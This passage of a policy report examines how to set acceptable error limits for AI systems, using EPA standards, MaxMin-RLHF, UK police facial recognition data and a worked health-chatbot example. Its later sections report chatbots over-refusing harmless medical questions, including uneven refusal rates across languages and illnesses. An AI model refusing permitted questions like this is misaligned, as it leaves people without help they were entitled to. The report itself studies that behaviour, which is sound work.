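Environmental regulators often base limits on the people a hazard harms most rather than the people who fear it most. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set its main air-quality standards at a level that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The Senate committee behind the law wanted the standards to protect sensitive groups such as people with asthma. For its first lead standard, in 1978, the EPA treated children aged one to five as the sensitive group. It aimed to keep 99.5% of them below 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, regardless of whether they or their parents were worried about lead.

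The committee wanted to protect a representative sample of each sensitive group, not its most sensitive member, so the law resembles the percentile form of the rule. Buchak's approach weighs harms against benefits. The law is stricter in this respect, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these standards.

Toxicologists protect susceptible people with a standard safety factor. They commonly take the highest dose that did not harm laboratory animals and divide it by 10 in case humans are more sensitive than the animals. They divide by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. Toxicologists can replace either 10 with a different number when they have better data.

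An AI developer could make a similar adjustment by measuring how often errors injure users in each group. If one in 1,000 wrong answers about medicines injures a typical user, but one in 100 injures a user with diabetes, keeping injuries below one per 100,000 answers would require an error rate below 1% for typical users and below 0.1% for users with diabetes. A survey of risk tolerance would find the lower limit only if people with diabetes knew about their extra risk and answered accordingly.

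### Max-min training

Some AI researchers have built protection for the worst-off group into training. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

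Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained a separate reward model for each group and repeatedly improved the chatbot for whichever group had the lowest score. They looked for the way of answering, π, that maximises the smallest *R*ᵤ(π), the average reward for group *u*, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The resulting answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. With a single reward model and a ten-to-one majority, the win rates were 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority.

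The majority lost nothing, but it may lose something when the choice is a safety limit. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones. A review can be both, but a filter cannot apply both a strict and a loose cut-off to the same message.

Max-min training also does not necessarily favour the most risk-averse group, because the result depends on how developers compare losses between groups. In the original filter example, the loose setting missed 200 harmful messages and blocked 1,998 harmless ones, while the strict setting missed 50 and blocked 19,980. The table gives each group's total loss, measured first in false alarms and then in missed harms.

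| One missed harm is as bad as | Loose, in false alarms | Strict, in false alarms | Loose, in missed harms | Strict, in missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false alarms | 11,998 | 22,480 | 240 | 450 |
| 500 false alarms | 101,998 | 44,980 | 204 | 90 |

A max-min developer chooses the strict setting if losses are counted in false alarms, because the larger loss is 44,980 at that setting and 101,998 at the loose one. Counting in missed harms reverses the choice, because the larger loss is then 450 at the strict setting and 240 at the loose one. Reward models have a similar problem. People's choices between pairs of answers reveal only differences in reward, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would fit the data equally well but could change which group appears worst off.

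Small groups pose another difficulty, because each group's reward model learns only from that group's answers and is unreliable when there are few of them. When Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment for *SharedRep-RLHF*, they found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. Their method instead learns what the groups have in common from everyone's answers and uses each group's own data only for the differences. This raised the chatbot's win rate in comparisons by up to 20%.

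Later methods treat max-min as one end of a scale. *Projection Optimization* (2025) describes it as the extreme case of a family of rules. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a company that can afford human answers to only some questions and has an AI model guess the rest. They use an adjustable setting to decide whose opinions to collect. At one end, the setting maximises average accuracy, and towards the other it approaches max-min. At the intermediate value they tested, an improvement for someone with an accuracy score of 0.6 counts about four times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9.

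Ding and colleagues also gave extra weight to a chosen group. Using human answers to 20% of the questions, they closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on AI guesses and training only on correct answers. But the people in that experiment were simulated profiles, and the method protects those whose views the AI guesses badly, whether cautious or bold.

### One person's veto

Under the strict rule, one person who accepts no errors can keep a product off the market. If 1 person in 10,000 would accept no errors, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including at least one such person, and a sample of 50,000 has a 99% chance. The limit would then depend mainly on how many people the company surveyed.

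Defenders can reply that only the strict form gives anyone a veto. Buchak's version excludes unreasonable answers, although someone has to decide which fears are reasonable. Setting the limit at a percentile avoids that judgement, but it can leave a small minority unprotected even when they have excellent reasons for their fears. For example, the 5th percentile would protect the targets of faked images if they were 10% of the population but not if they were 3%.

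Using the most cautious group's average also removes the veto, but it makes the choice of groups important. The image-rating study described earlier had 30 groups of about 21 people each. Even if all 30 groups had identical views, chance would make the strictest appear nearly half a standard deviation more cautious than the overall average. A company that picks the strictest of many small groups may be responding to sampling error, so it should check the result with a new sample.

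### Overstated fear

If the survey asks people which limit they would prefer, the lowest-tolerance rule gives them no reason to exaggerate their fears. The strictest person gets the limit they want by answering honestly. Everyone else wants a looser limit, and exaggerating could only make it stricter. Setting the limit at a percentile of the answers also gives people no reason to exaggerate.

People again have an incentive to understate their risk tolerance if a company averages the answers of the most cautious group, because a member who wants a stricter limit than the others can lower the average by answering zero. They also have this incentive if the survey asks for the highest risk they would accept, since someone who would prefer 1% but tolerate 4% has a reason to say 1%. A company can reduce this problem by asking people to choose between complete settings, as in the filter survey proposed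 earlier, and then using a percentile of their choices.

### Blocked and delayed benefits

A cautious limit can keep a useful product from people who would gain from it. If the medical chatbot's error rate is 3%, the risk-averse limit of 2.4% rules it out, even though each use is worth an average of 0.37 right answers. Over a million uses, people would lose the equivalent of 370,000 right answers.

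The worst-case rule is hard to defend because it lets no benefit, however large, compensate for even a small chance of harm. Under Buchak's formula, larger benefits raise the limit. If a right answer were worth 5 instead of 1, the risk-averse limit would rise from 2.4% to 10.6%.

The limit also depends on what people would do without the product. For someone with no doctor, not using the chatbot might be worth −2 instead of 0, which would raise the risk-averse limit to 7.4%. If the alternative is a clinic that gives equally harmful wrong advice 5% of the time, even the most cautious patient should prefer a chatbot that does so 3% of the time. A company that treats refusal as risk-free will set the limit too low for some of the people it means to protect.

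### False alarms that fall on the cautious

A strict filter can do the most harm to the group that asked for it. For example, a community might make up 10% of a chatbot's users and want strong protection from abuse. If the filter often wrongly flags the community's slang, or its members' accounts of abuse they have suffered, the community could receive 40% of the false alarms.

Across all users, moving from the loose setting to the strict one adds about 120 blocks for each additional harm caught. If the community gets 10% of the benefit and 40% of the added blocks, its ratio is four times as high, at about 480. Members who consider a missed harm as bad as 240 false alarms would choose the strict setting if they saw only the overall figures, but not if they saw their community's.

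The cautious group can still have good reason to want protection, so the company should show them both error rates for their own messages before asking them to choose. It should also retrain the filter on their language, which could reduce both errors. Where only the user is harmed, the company can offer separate settings, as Thoma suggests for attitudes to risk. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) similarly trains a separate reward model for each country's point of view. But separate settings cannot protect the targets of faked images, because someone else chooses the setting.

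## Weighting tolerance by exposure

People targeted by faked images cannot choose a stricter setting for themselves, but a company could give their views more weight when it sets one limit for everybody. A rule based on exposure does this for anyone a system is likely to harm. It weights each group's tolerance by the group's share of the expected harm, so the weights depend on how much risk people face rather than how worried they are.

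### The exposure formula

The expected harm to one person in a year is:

*E* = *n* × *e* × *s* × (1 − *a*)

Here *n* is how often the person comes into contact with the system, *e* is the error rate for that person's group, *s* is the severity of an error, including susceptibility, and *a* is the share of the harm that the person could easily avoid. Multiplying *E* by the number of people in a group gives the group's total expected harm, and dividing that by the total for all groups gives the group's weight.

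In a hypothetical example, a supermarket's cameras compare shoppers' faces with photos of suspected thieves. The software makes more mistakes with the faces of people who live nearby. They have no other shop within reach, and guards stop them in front of their neighbours.

| | Nearby residents | Other shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 800 |
| Visits per person per year | 100 | 50 |
| False matches per visit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
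| Severity of a false match | 2 | 1 |
| Share of harm they could avoid | 0% | 50% |
| Expected harm per person per year | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Share of total expected harm | 91% | 9% |
| Highest false match rate they would accept | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

An ordinary average of everyone's tolerance gives a limit of about 1 in 12,000. Weighting by expected harm gives about 1 in 55,000, because the residents are a fifth of the shoppers but suffer nine-tenths of the harm.

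The table leaves out the risk to shop workers when the cameras miss a violent thief. A formula that counted only false matches would give those workers no say and would push the company towards switching the cameras off. The formula should therefore add up the expected harm from both missed threats and false alarms.

### An average, a cap or separate limits

One drawback of a weighted average is that the weights depend on the error rates it is meant to control. Suppose the supermarket improves its software until residents also have a false match rate of 1 in 50,000. Their share of the expected harm falls to 67%, so the weighted limit loosens from 1 in 55,000 to 1 in 25,000. The company can avoid this by calculating the weights before it makes improvements and keeping them fixed.

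The average can also leave exposed people with far more risk than they would accept. In the image-generator example, 90 people would accept a failure rate of up to 5%, and 10 frequent targets would accept up to 0.1%. Even if the targets suffer 90% of the harm, the weighted arithmetic mean is 0.59%, nearly six times their limit.

A cap on the risk to the most exposed person prevents this. Suppose the supermarket caps each person's risk of a false match at 1% per year. A resident who shops every day currently faces about 3.6%, so the false match rate for residents would have to fall to about 1 in 36,000. The cap protects that resident however many other shoppers gain from the cameras. But it doesn't account for how many people are near the limit, and someone still has to decide what the limit should be.

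The company could instead set a limit that each group's error rate must meet separately. If the limit is 1 in 20,000, the cameras pass on their overall rate of about 1 in 21,000 visits but fail for residents. This version needs the least information, because testers can measure error rates before anyone has used the system. However, equal error rates do not mean equal risk. Residents visit twice as often as other shoppers, so at the same error rate they would still face twice as many false matches.

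The company can set a separate limit for each group while using the same cut-off for everyone. Separate cut-offs can raise legal problems. The company can instead keep improving the software, or tighten the single cut-off, until the results for every group are within that group's limit.

### Who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides

A defender of cost-benefit analysis could repeat the earlier objection that giving more exposed people extra weight counts the same harm twice. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson answers this in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), where he objects to adding up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. A large benefit to shoppers does not by itself justify a risk to a resident who gets little of it.

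Hansson starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Applied strictly, this right would forbid driving, so he allows exceptions. Imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian can accept the danger from other people's cars because she may drive too, and because ambulances and delivery vans serve her.

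In *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), Hélène Hermansson and Hansson turn this approach into questions about three roles: those who are exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. They ask, among other things, whether the exposed people share in the benefits, whether they know about the risk and have a say in it, and whether the decision-maker profits from exposing others. One person can have all three roles, as a mountaineer does. The case for giving exposed people more weight is strongest when the roles belong to different people.

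Hansson's argument fits a cap or separate limits better than a weighted average, which still lets a large enough group of beneficiaries outweigh the people at risk. A critic can rightly reply that "fair" is too vague to produce a number, and that people who would suffer from a missed harm also have a right to protection. The three roles help a company decide whose tolerance to measure, but not how much risk to allow.

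### The benzene rule

The EPA used a cap of this kind in its 1989 rule on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. A federal court had ruled in 1987 that the agency must first decide, without considering cost, what level of risk is acceptable, and then add a margin of safety.

In the first step, the EPA estimated the maximum individual risk, which is the lifetime chance of cancer for someone who breathes the highest concentration near a plant for 70 years. It presumed that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable, though it also considered other evidence. In the second step, where it could consider cost, it aimed to lower the risk to below about 1 in 1 million for as many people as possible. Congress preserved this approach when it rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1990.

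The second step partly makes up for the cap's failure to account for how many people are exposed. Suppose ten people live near one plant and each has a 1 in 5,000 lifetime risk of cancer from it, while a million people live near another and each has a 1 in 20,000 risk. The first plant exceeds the cap even though it would cause only 0.002 cancers on average, while the second would cause 50 and still meet the cap.

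Few people spend 70 years at the most polluted spot, so the EPA's calculation describes a largely hypothetical person. That makes it cautious, and nobody has to find and question the most exposed resident. An AI developer could similarly calculate the risk to someone who uses a product all day, or to someone whose face is most often misidentified by facial recognition software.

### False matches in the UK police database

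Most parts of the exposure formula can be roughly estimated for British police's use of retrospective facial recognition. Officers compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, with photos taken on arrest. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos.

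The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the match threshold is the minimum score a photo needs to appear in the results. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also some correct ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, reports a test of the software using pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photos. The database included the volunteer's own photo in some searches but not in others, where any match was therefore false.

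At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for searches with white faces, 4.0% with Asian faces and 5.5% with Black faces. The table shows how the rates change with the threshold.

| Match threshold | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found, all groups | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| False positives, all groups | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
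| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 0.8, Black women's faces produced false matches about 100 times as often as white women's. That ratio is unreliable, because the figure for white women amounts to roughly one false match in 800 searches. But the rate for Black women is high even allowing for its margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way.

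Ratios are also a poor guide to which threshold is best. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the ratio of Black women's false match rate to white women's from about 5 to about 100, yet it makes false matches much rarer for both. A police force that tried only to keep the ratio low would choose the lower threshold, which exposes everyone to more false matches. Limiting each group's false match rate avoids this. With a limit of 3%, for example, a threshold of 0.8 meets the limit overall but not for Black women or Asian men, while 0.85 meets it for every group.

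These percentages probably understate false matches in real use. At the same threshold, a database 100 times as large offers about 100 times as many chances of a false match, unless officers narrow the search.

### The higher threshold and its reversal

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, have refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of test searches. In the laboratory's results, the software achieved that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the differences between groups are large.

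Police had briefly used a higher threshold, according to internal documents cited by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The Council ordered an increase in the threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches that returned potential matches had fallen from 56% to 14%.

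That fall does not show how many good leads the police lost. If the higher threshold still found at least 92% of the people who were in the database, as even the strictest setting did in the laboratory's test, then at most about 15% of searches had anyone to find (92% of 15% is already about 14%). In that case, at least 41 of every 56 searches that used to return potential matches would have returned only the wrong people.

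However, most of the test pictures were sharp and well posed. CCTV images are often neither, so the higher threshold may also have removed many genuine matches. The police could check how many of the right suspects in solved cases it would have removed from the results. They would need that figure to work out how many false matches they accepted for each additional suspect found.

The forces had a serious argument, because a missed match can leave a violent offender free, and victims of crime are exposed to that error. A higher threshold can also affect groups unequally. At 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it found the right person in only 83% of searches for Black men, compared with 99% for Asian men. Police also use these searches to identify missing people, so a missing Black man would be less likely to be found.

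### Who was exposed and who decided

The National Physical Laboratory points out that the risk of a false match falls on people in the database, who may become suspects. A false match does not directly harm the unknown person in the picture. Most false matches are with people from the same demographic group as that person.

The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top result in false matches at a threshold of 0.7. It assumed that the people police searched for had the same mix of gender and ethnicity as the people they arrested. The first column below is calculated from the arrest figures the laboratory used.

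| Group | Share of people searched for | Share of false top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

The test database had about the same number of photos from each group, so the last column also shows roughly how likely one person's photo is to come up by mistake. A white man's photo was about as likely to do so as an Asian man's, and almost twice as likely as a Black man's, because police search for white men much more often, even though the software makes fewer mistakes with them. A Black woman's photo was less likely to come up by mistake than one from any group except Asian women, even though the error rate was highest for Black women.

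The order changes again across the whole population, because most people have no custody photo. Police arrest Black men about two and a half times as often per head as white men. If custody photos follow the same pattern, the average Black man is about 1.4 times as exposed as the average white man. This estimate is rough because some people are arrested repeatedly, but it shows that a company or police force must specify the population when it calculates exposure.

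Exposure can also be unequal because a system is used on some groups more often than others, even if the software is unbiased. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), a blog's account of a Guardian story, reports on 271 scans that officers made with smartphones in 2025. People from ethnic minorities were 24% of those scanned, but about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested. Per head, officers scanned them about four times as often as everyone else, so they would have been that much more exposed to the software's mistakes even if its error rates were the same for every group.

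Severity is harder to estimate. Two people are supposed to check each match, and officers must look for other evidence before acting. If the checks catch 99% of false matches, they cut everyone's exposure a hundredfold. Wilding and Boffey found that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake. Avoidance is close to zero, because people cannot opt out of a search and may never learn about it.

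By Hansson's test, the roles of risk-bearer, decision-maker and beneficiary were badly separated. People with custody photos bore the risk of false matches, while police bodies raised the threshold and lowered it again. The extra leads benefited the police, victims and the wider public, including people in the database. People with custody photos could not object, because the Home Office did not publish the findings until more than a year later. Even the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the bias.

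### What changed in 2026

The Home Office had asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which also summarises a Guardian story, describes the inspectors' November report. Some investigators did not know that a match is not evidence, and some acted on matches without enough further checks. The human safeguard is therefore weaker in practice than in theory. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted, which exposed people who should not have been in the database.

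A week earlier, the government had announced new laws. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. It gives no maximum error rate for any group. In 2025, the Home Office had said that operational tests of less biased replacement software would start early in 2026, but it now expects forces to be able to adopt it from 2027.

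According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government considered a survey of 3,920 adults, chosen to represent England and Wales, and held separate discussions with under-represented groups. A representative survey gives each adult an equal say, so it resembles an ordinary average. An exposure-weighted survey would recruit many more people with custody photos and many more victims of the crimes police use the system to solve.

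Police can also act before a law requires it. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. Everyone who walks past the camera is exposed. Wilding and Boffey mention Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, who says police detained him for 30 minutes after live cameras wrongly identified him.

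### Models that listen to a message's targets

Developers of chatbots and content filters can apply the same idea to their training labels. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning, which trains a model to predict how each rater would judge a comment. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system selects matching raters and combines their predicted verdicts. When content moderators chose their own juries, the results changed for 14% of comments.

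Jury learning could correct the error in the earlier example, where a majority vote labels insults harmless. If a developer gives members of the targeted community seven of the twelve jury seats, the jury labels the insults harmful. But that jury would be no better than any other at judging insults aimed at anyone else.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein, 2023) describes a system that predicts which group a message targets, then how members of that group would rate it. The system was 22% better than the baseline at predicting individual raters' scores. The paper also found that questions about people's experiences online could replace much of the demographic information, so a company could rely less on gender or race as stand-ins for having suffered abuse.

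One newer method, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2026, lets a developer give a chosen group extra weight when deciding whose opinions to collect. None of these methods calculates exposure. They can identify the targets of a message, but a developer still has to find out how often people receive such messages and how much harm the messages do. The developer also chooses the jury or the weights, so the people at risk gain only as much influence as the developer allows.

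### Experts' judgments of vulnerability

A developer without exposure data could start with expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate how vulnerable people and organisations in seven roles are to each of 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. They defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure and sensitivity, and their "sensitivity" is close to what this report calls susceptibility.

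The experts considered AI users and people affected by AI, whether or not they use it, the most vulnerable. Both groups had median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. The experts agreed, for example, that users are extremely vulnerable to AI concentrating power in a few hands. Developers mostly received 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power and data mostly received 2.

Ratings by industry were more specific. The media and telecommunications sector was among the most vulnerable to disinformation and loss of privacy, and the national security sector was among the most vulnerable to weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous AI capabilities. Finance was highly vulnerable to fraud and security flaws. Health care scored 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

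The panel gave the most responsibility for reducing these risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Affected people mostly scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. In Hansson's terms, the people who decide are not the ones who bear the risk. Saeri and colleagues argue that separating responsibility from exposure weakens the incentive to act, since a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the cost while others get most of the benefit.

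The ratings can help developers decide where to measure exposure first, but they cannot serve directly as weights. A score of 4 does not mean twice as much expected harm as a score of 2, and when a group is rated 4 or 5 on almost every risk, a developer learns little about which one matters most to that group. The experts also rated roles, not demographic groups, so "affected people" includes both a teenager whose classmates make fake pictures of her and a retired man who rarely goes online.

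### People who leave and people who get used to it

Exposure records usually cover only people who still use a system. Suppose 100 members of a social network each receive 50 abusive AI-generated messages a year, and 900 others each receive 2. The first group receives 74% of the abuse. If 80 of its members leave because of the abuse, the remaining 20 receive only 36%. The group's weight roughly halves, and the average per user falls from 6.8 messages to about 3, even though the network filters abuse no better than before.

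A company should therefore survey former users and people who never joined, and count what they lose by avoiding the system. Someone who leaves a network to escape abuse may lose contact with friends or customers. The *a* in the formula should include only harm that people can escape without losing much.

People who stay exposed to a risk may become less concerned because it is familiar. Suppose warehouse workers bear 80% of the expected harm from a robot that sometimes fails to stop for people. Having grown used to it, they say they would accept a failure rate of 10%, while everyone else would accept 2%. Weighting each group's answer by its share of the harm gives a limit of 8.4%, so giving the workers more say loosens the limit.

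That may be justified if they know something others don't, such as how easy the robot is to dodge, but not if they fear for their jobs or have stopped noticing the danger. The company could compare their answers with injury records and the answers of new workers. A cap on individual risk would give some protection because it stays the same when the most exposed people lower their expectations.

### Chosen and imposed exposure

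The person with the most exposure may have chosen it. An enthusiast who tests an experimental chatbot for ten hours a day could outweigh dozens of occasional users, even though the enthusiast could close the program at any time. The formula uses *a* to adjust for this, so if the enthusiast could easily avoid 95% of the harm, only 5% of it counts.

Deciding what people can easily avoid is difficult. A job applicant could escape an employer's screening software by not applying, but would lose the chance of the job. A lonely person could stop talking to a companion chatbot, but may depend on it. A company that sets *a* too high will give these people too little weight, and it has an incentive to do so. It would be safer to assume that people cannot avoid a system unless a similar alternative is available and they know about it.

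### When everyone is equally exposed

If everyone has the same expected harm, each group's share of the harm equals its share of the population, so the weighted average becomes an ordinary average and the cap applies to everybody alike. The clearest case is a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Exposure would give nobody's tolerance extra weight, so a limit on such a risk would depend on the other choices already discussed, such as whether to use the mean or the median and how much to protect the cautious.

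Most catastrophes would not affect people so evenly. Saeri and colleagues give more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophe. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, so an AI-assisted cyberattack on that scale might kill many hospital patients in one country and nobody in another. Exposure weights would still matter, but forecasts of who would die may be too uncertain to set them.

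People who are equally exposed to a risk can still differ greatly in how much they benefit and how much power they have to decide. A developer's owners might face the same chance of dying in a global catastrophe as a farmer who has never used AI, but the owners stand to make far more money if the catastrophe does not happen, and they can stop the project. Hansson's questions about who benefits and who decides still apply when the exposure formula gives everyone the same weight.

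## One error limit worked out under each rule

A hypothetical health chatbot shows how much the choice of rule matters when the people and their answers stay the same. Many people already use AI chatbots for health information. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had done so in the past year.

The invented chatbot has 100,000 users, who ask it a million questions a year. Its developer asks three groups of users for the maximum number of harmful answers they would accept per 10,000. Group C might be people with a long-term illness who consult the chatbot about once a week.

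| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of questions | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Questions per person per year | 3.3 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmful answers accepted per 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Yearly risk this means for one person | 1 in 300 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 200 |

The starting assumptions are that the chatbot makes errors equally often for everyone and that every harmful answer does the same damage. Each group's share of the exposure therefore equals its share of the questions.

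Group A would accept ten times as many errors per answer as group C. But members of C ask 15 times as many questions, so over a year they would accept 1.5 times as many errors as members of A. C would have ranked as the most tolerant group in a survey about yearly risk. Weighting C's survey response by exposure may therefore count its heavy use twice, since the response may already reflect that use.

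All three limits are far below the rates of unsafe answers found in tests of real chatbots. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) found that 5% to 13% of answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot, or 500 to 1,300 per 10,000. Not every unsafe answer injures someone, but the gap is still very large.

### The limit under each rule

The last column shows how many harmless questions the chatbot refuses. This number is assumed to be 400 divided by the error limit, so halving the limit doubles the refusals.

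| Rule | Calculation | Error limit per 10,000 | False refusals per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | A is more than half of users | 10 | 40 |
| Population mean | 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 | 7.3 | 55 |
| Geometric mean | 10^0.6 × 4^0.3 × 1^0.1 | 6.0 | 66 |
| Exposure-weighted mean | 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 | 3.7 | 108 |
| Exposure-weighted geometric mean | 10^0.2 × 4^0.3 × 1^0.5 | 2.4 | 167 |
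| Most risk-averse group | C's answer | 1 | 400 |

The strictest limit is a tenth of the loosest. Weighting by exposure halves the ordinary mean, to 3.7. Group A contributes 2.0 of that 3.7, although it has a fifth of the weight.

### What the refusals cost

As the limit gets stricter, each harmful answer prevented adds more false refusals. Tightening the limit from 10 to 3.7 prevents 6.3 harmful answers per 10,000 and adds 68 false refusals, about 11 for each harmful answer prevented. Tightening it from 3.7 to 1 prevents another 2.7 and adds 292 false refusals, about 108 for each. Someone who considers a harmful answer as bad as 50 false refusals would want the first change but not the second.

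If false refusals are proportional to exposure, group C receives half of them. At a limit of 1, that is 20,000 a year, or two per member, while group A receives about one for every seven or eight people. C also gets half of the benefit, so the number of false refusals per harmful answer prevented is the same for every group. But the rule that adopts C's own answer gives C the most false refusals.

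Refusals may not follow exposure in practice. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) put the same medical questions to GPT-4o in nine languages, and the model refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that an early public version of Anthropic's model refused almost every case of inherited metabolic disease but refused cases of adult autoimmune disease less consistently. A developer would have to count refusals by language and by illness to know whom they affect.

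A refusal can also injure someone. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on cases that doctors had referred to specialists. The systems' advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37%. Most questions to a health chatbot are less serious than these cases.

Even a small risk from refusals can change which limit is safest. Suppose one false refusal in 100 does as much damage as a harmful answer. A limit of 1 then leads to 5 harms per 10,000 questions, 1 from harmful answers and 4 from false refusals. The exposure-weighted limit leads to 4.8 (3.7 + 1.1). The safest limit is 2, which leads to 4 (2 + 2).

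An incident count that leaves out refusals would not show this. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proves the general point and illustrates it with a simulated system that starts to fail more often. Switching to a safer fallback cut failures from about 220 to 41. But when each use of the fallback counted as a fifth of a failure, the total loss rose from 220 to 229.

### When the chatbot errs more often for one group

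Now suppose the chatbot gives harmful answers five times as often to group C as to A and B. Chen and colleagues found gaps of about this size in tests of ten models, where 10.3% of answers in English scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. The exact ratios are uncertain because another AI model scored the answers, and its agreement with medical experts ranged from good in Thai to very poor in Japanese.

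If *x* is the error rate for A and B, the rate for C is 5*x*. Half of all questions come from C, so the average is 0.5*x* + 0.5 × 5*x*, or 3*x*. An average of 3.7 therefore means about 1.2 harmful answers per 10,000 for A and B each, and 6.2 for C.

| Average error rate per 10,000 | A and B | C | False refusals per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 40 |
| 7.3 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 55 |
| 3.7 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 108 |
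| 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 400 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 667 |

If the average limit is the population mean of 7.3, group C gets more errors than even group A would accept. Lowering the limit to C's own answer of 1 still leaves C with a rate of 1.7, more than it would accept. Since C now suffers 83% of the expected harm, the developer could recalculate the exposure weights. This lowers the weighted mean to 1.9, but C's rate is still 3.2.

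Only a limit on C's own error rate guarantees what C asked for. Meeting it requires an average error rate of 0.6 per 10,000 and results in about 667 false refusals per 10,000, six times as many as at an average of 3.7. The largest gap between the five averages is a factor of about four, from 10 to 2.4. Whether a limit applies to the average or to each group can therefore matter as much as the aggregation rule, and readers could not tell from a published limit of "3.7 per 10,000" whether the developer had applied it to the average or to each group.

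### Changing the answers and the weights

An auditor can start by changing one number at a time. The table shows what happens if group C's answer falls to a tenth of its original value or group A's doubles.

| Rule | Original limit | C would accept 0.1 | A would accept 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Population mean | 7.3 | 7.2 | 13.3 |
| Geometric mean | 6.0 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
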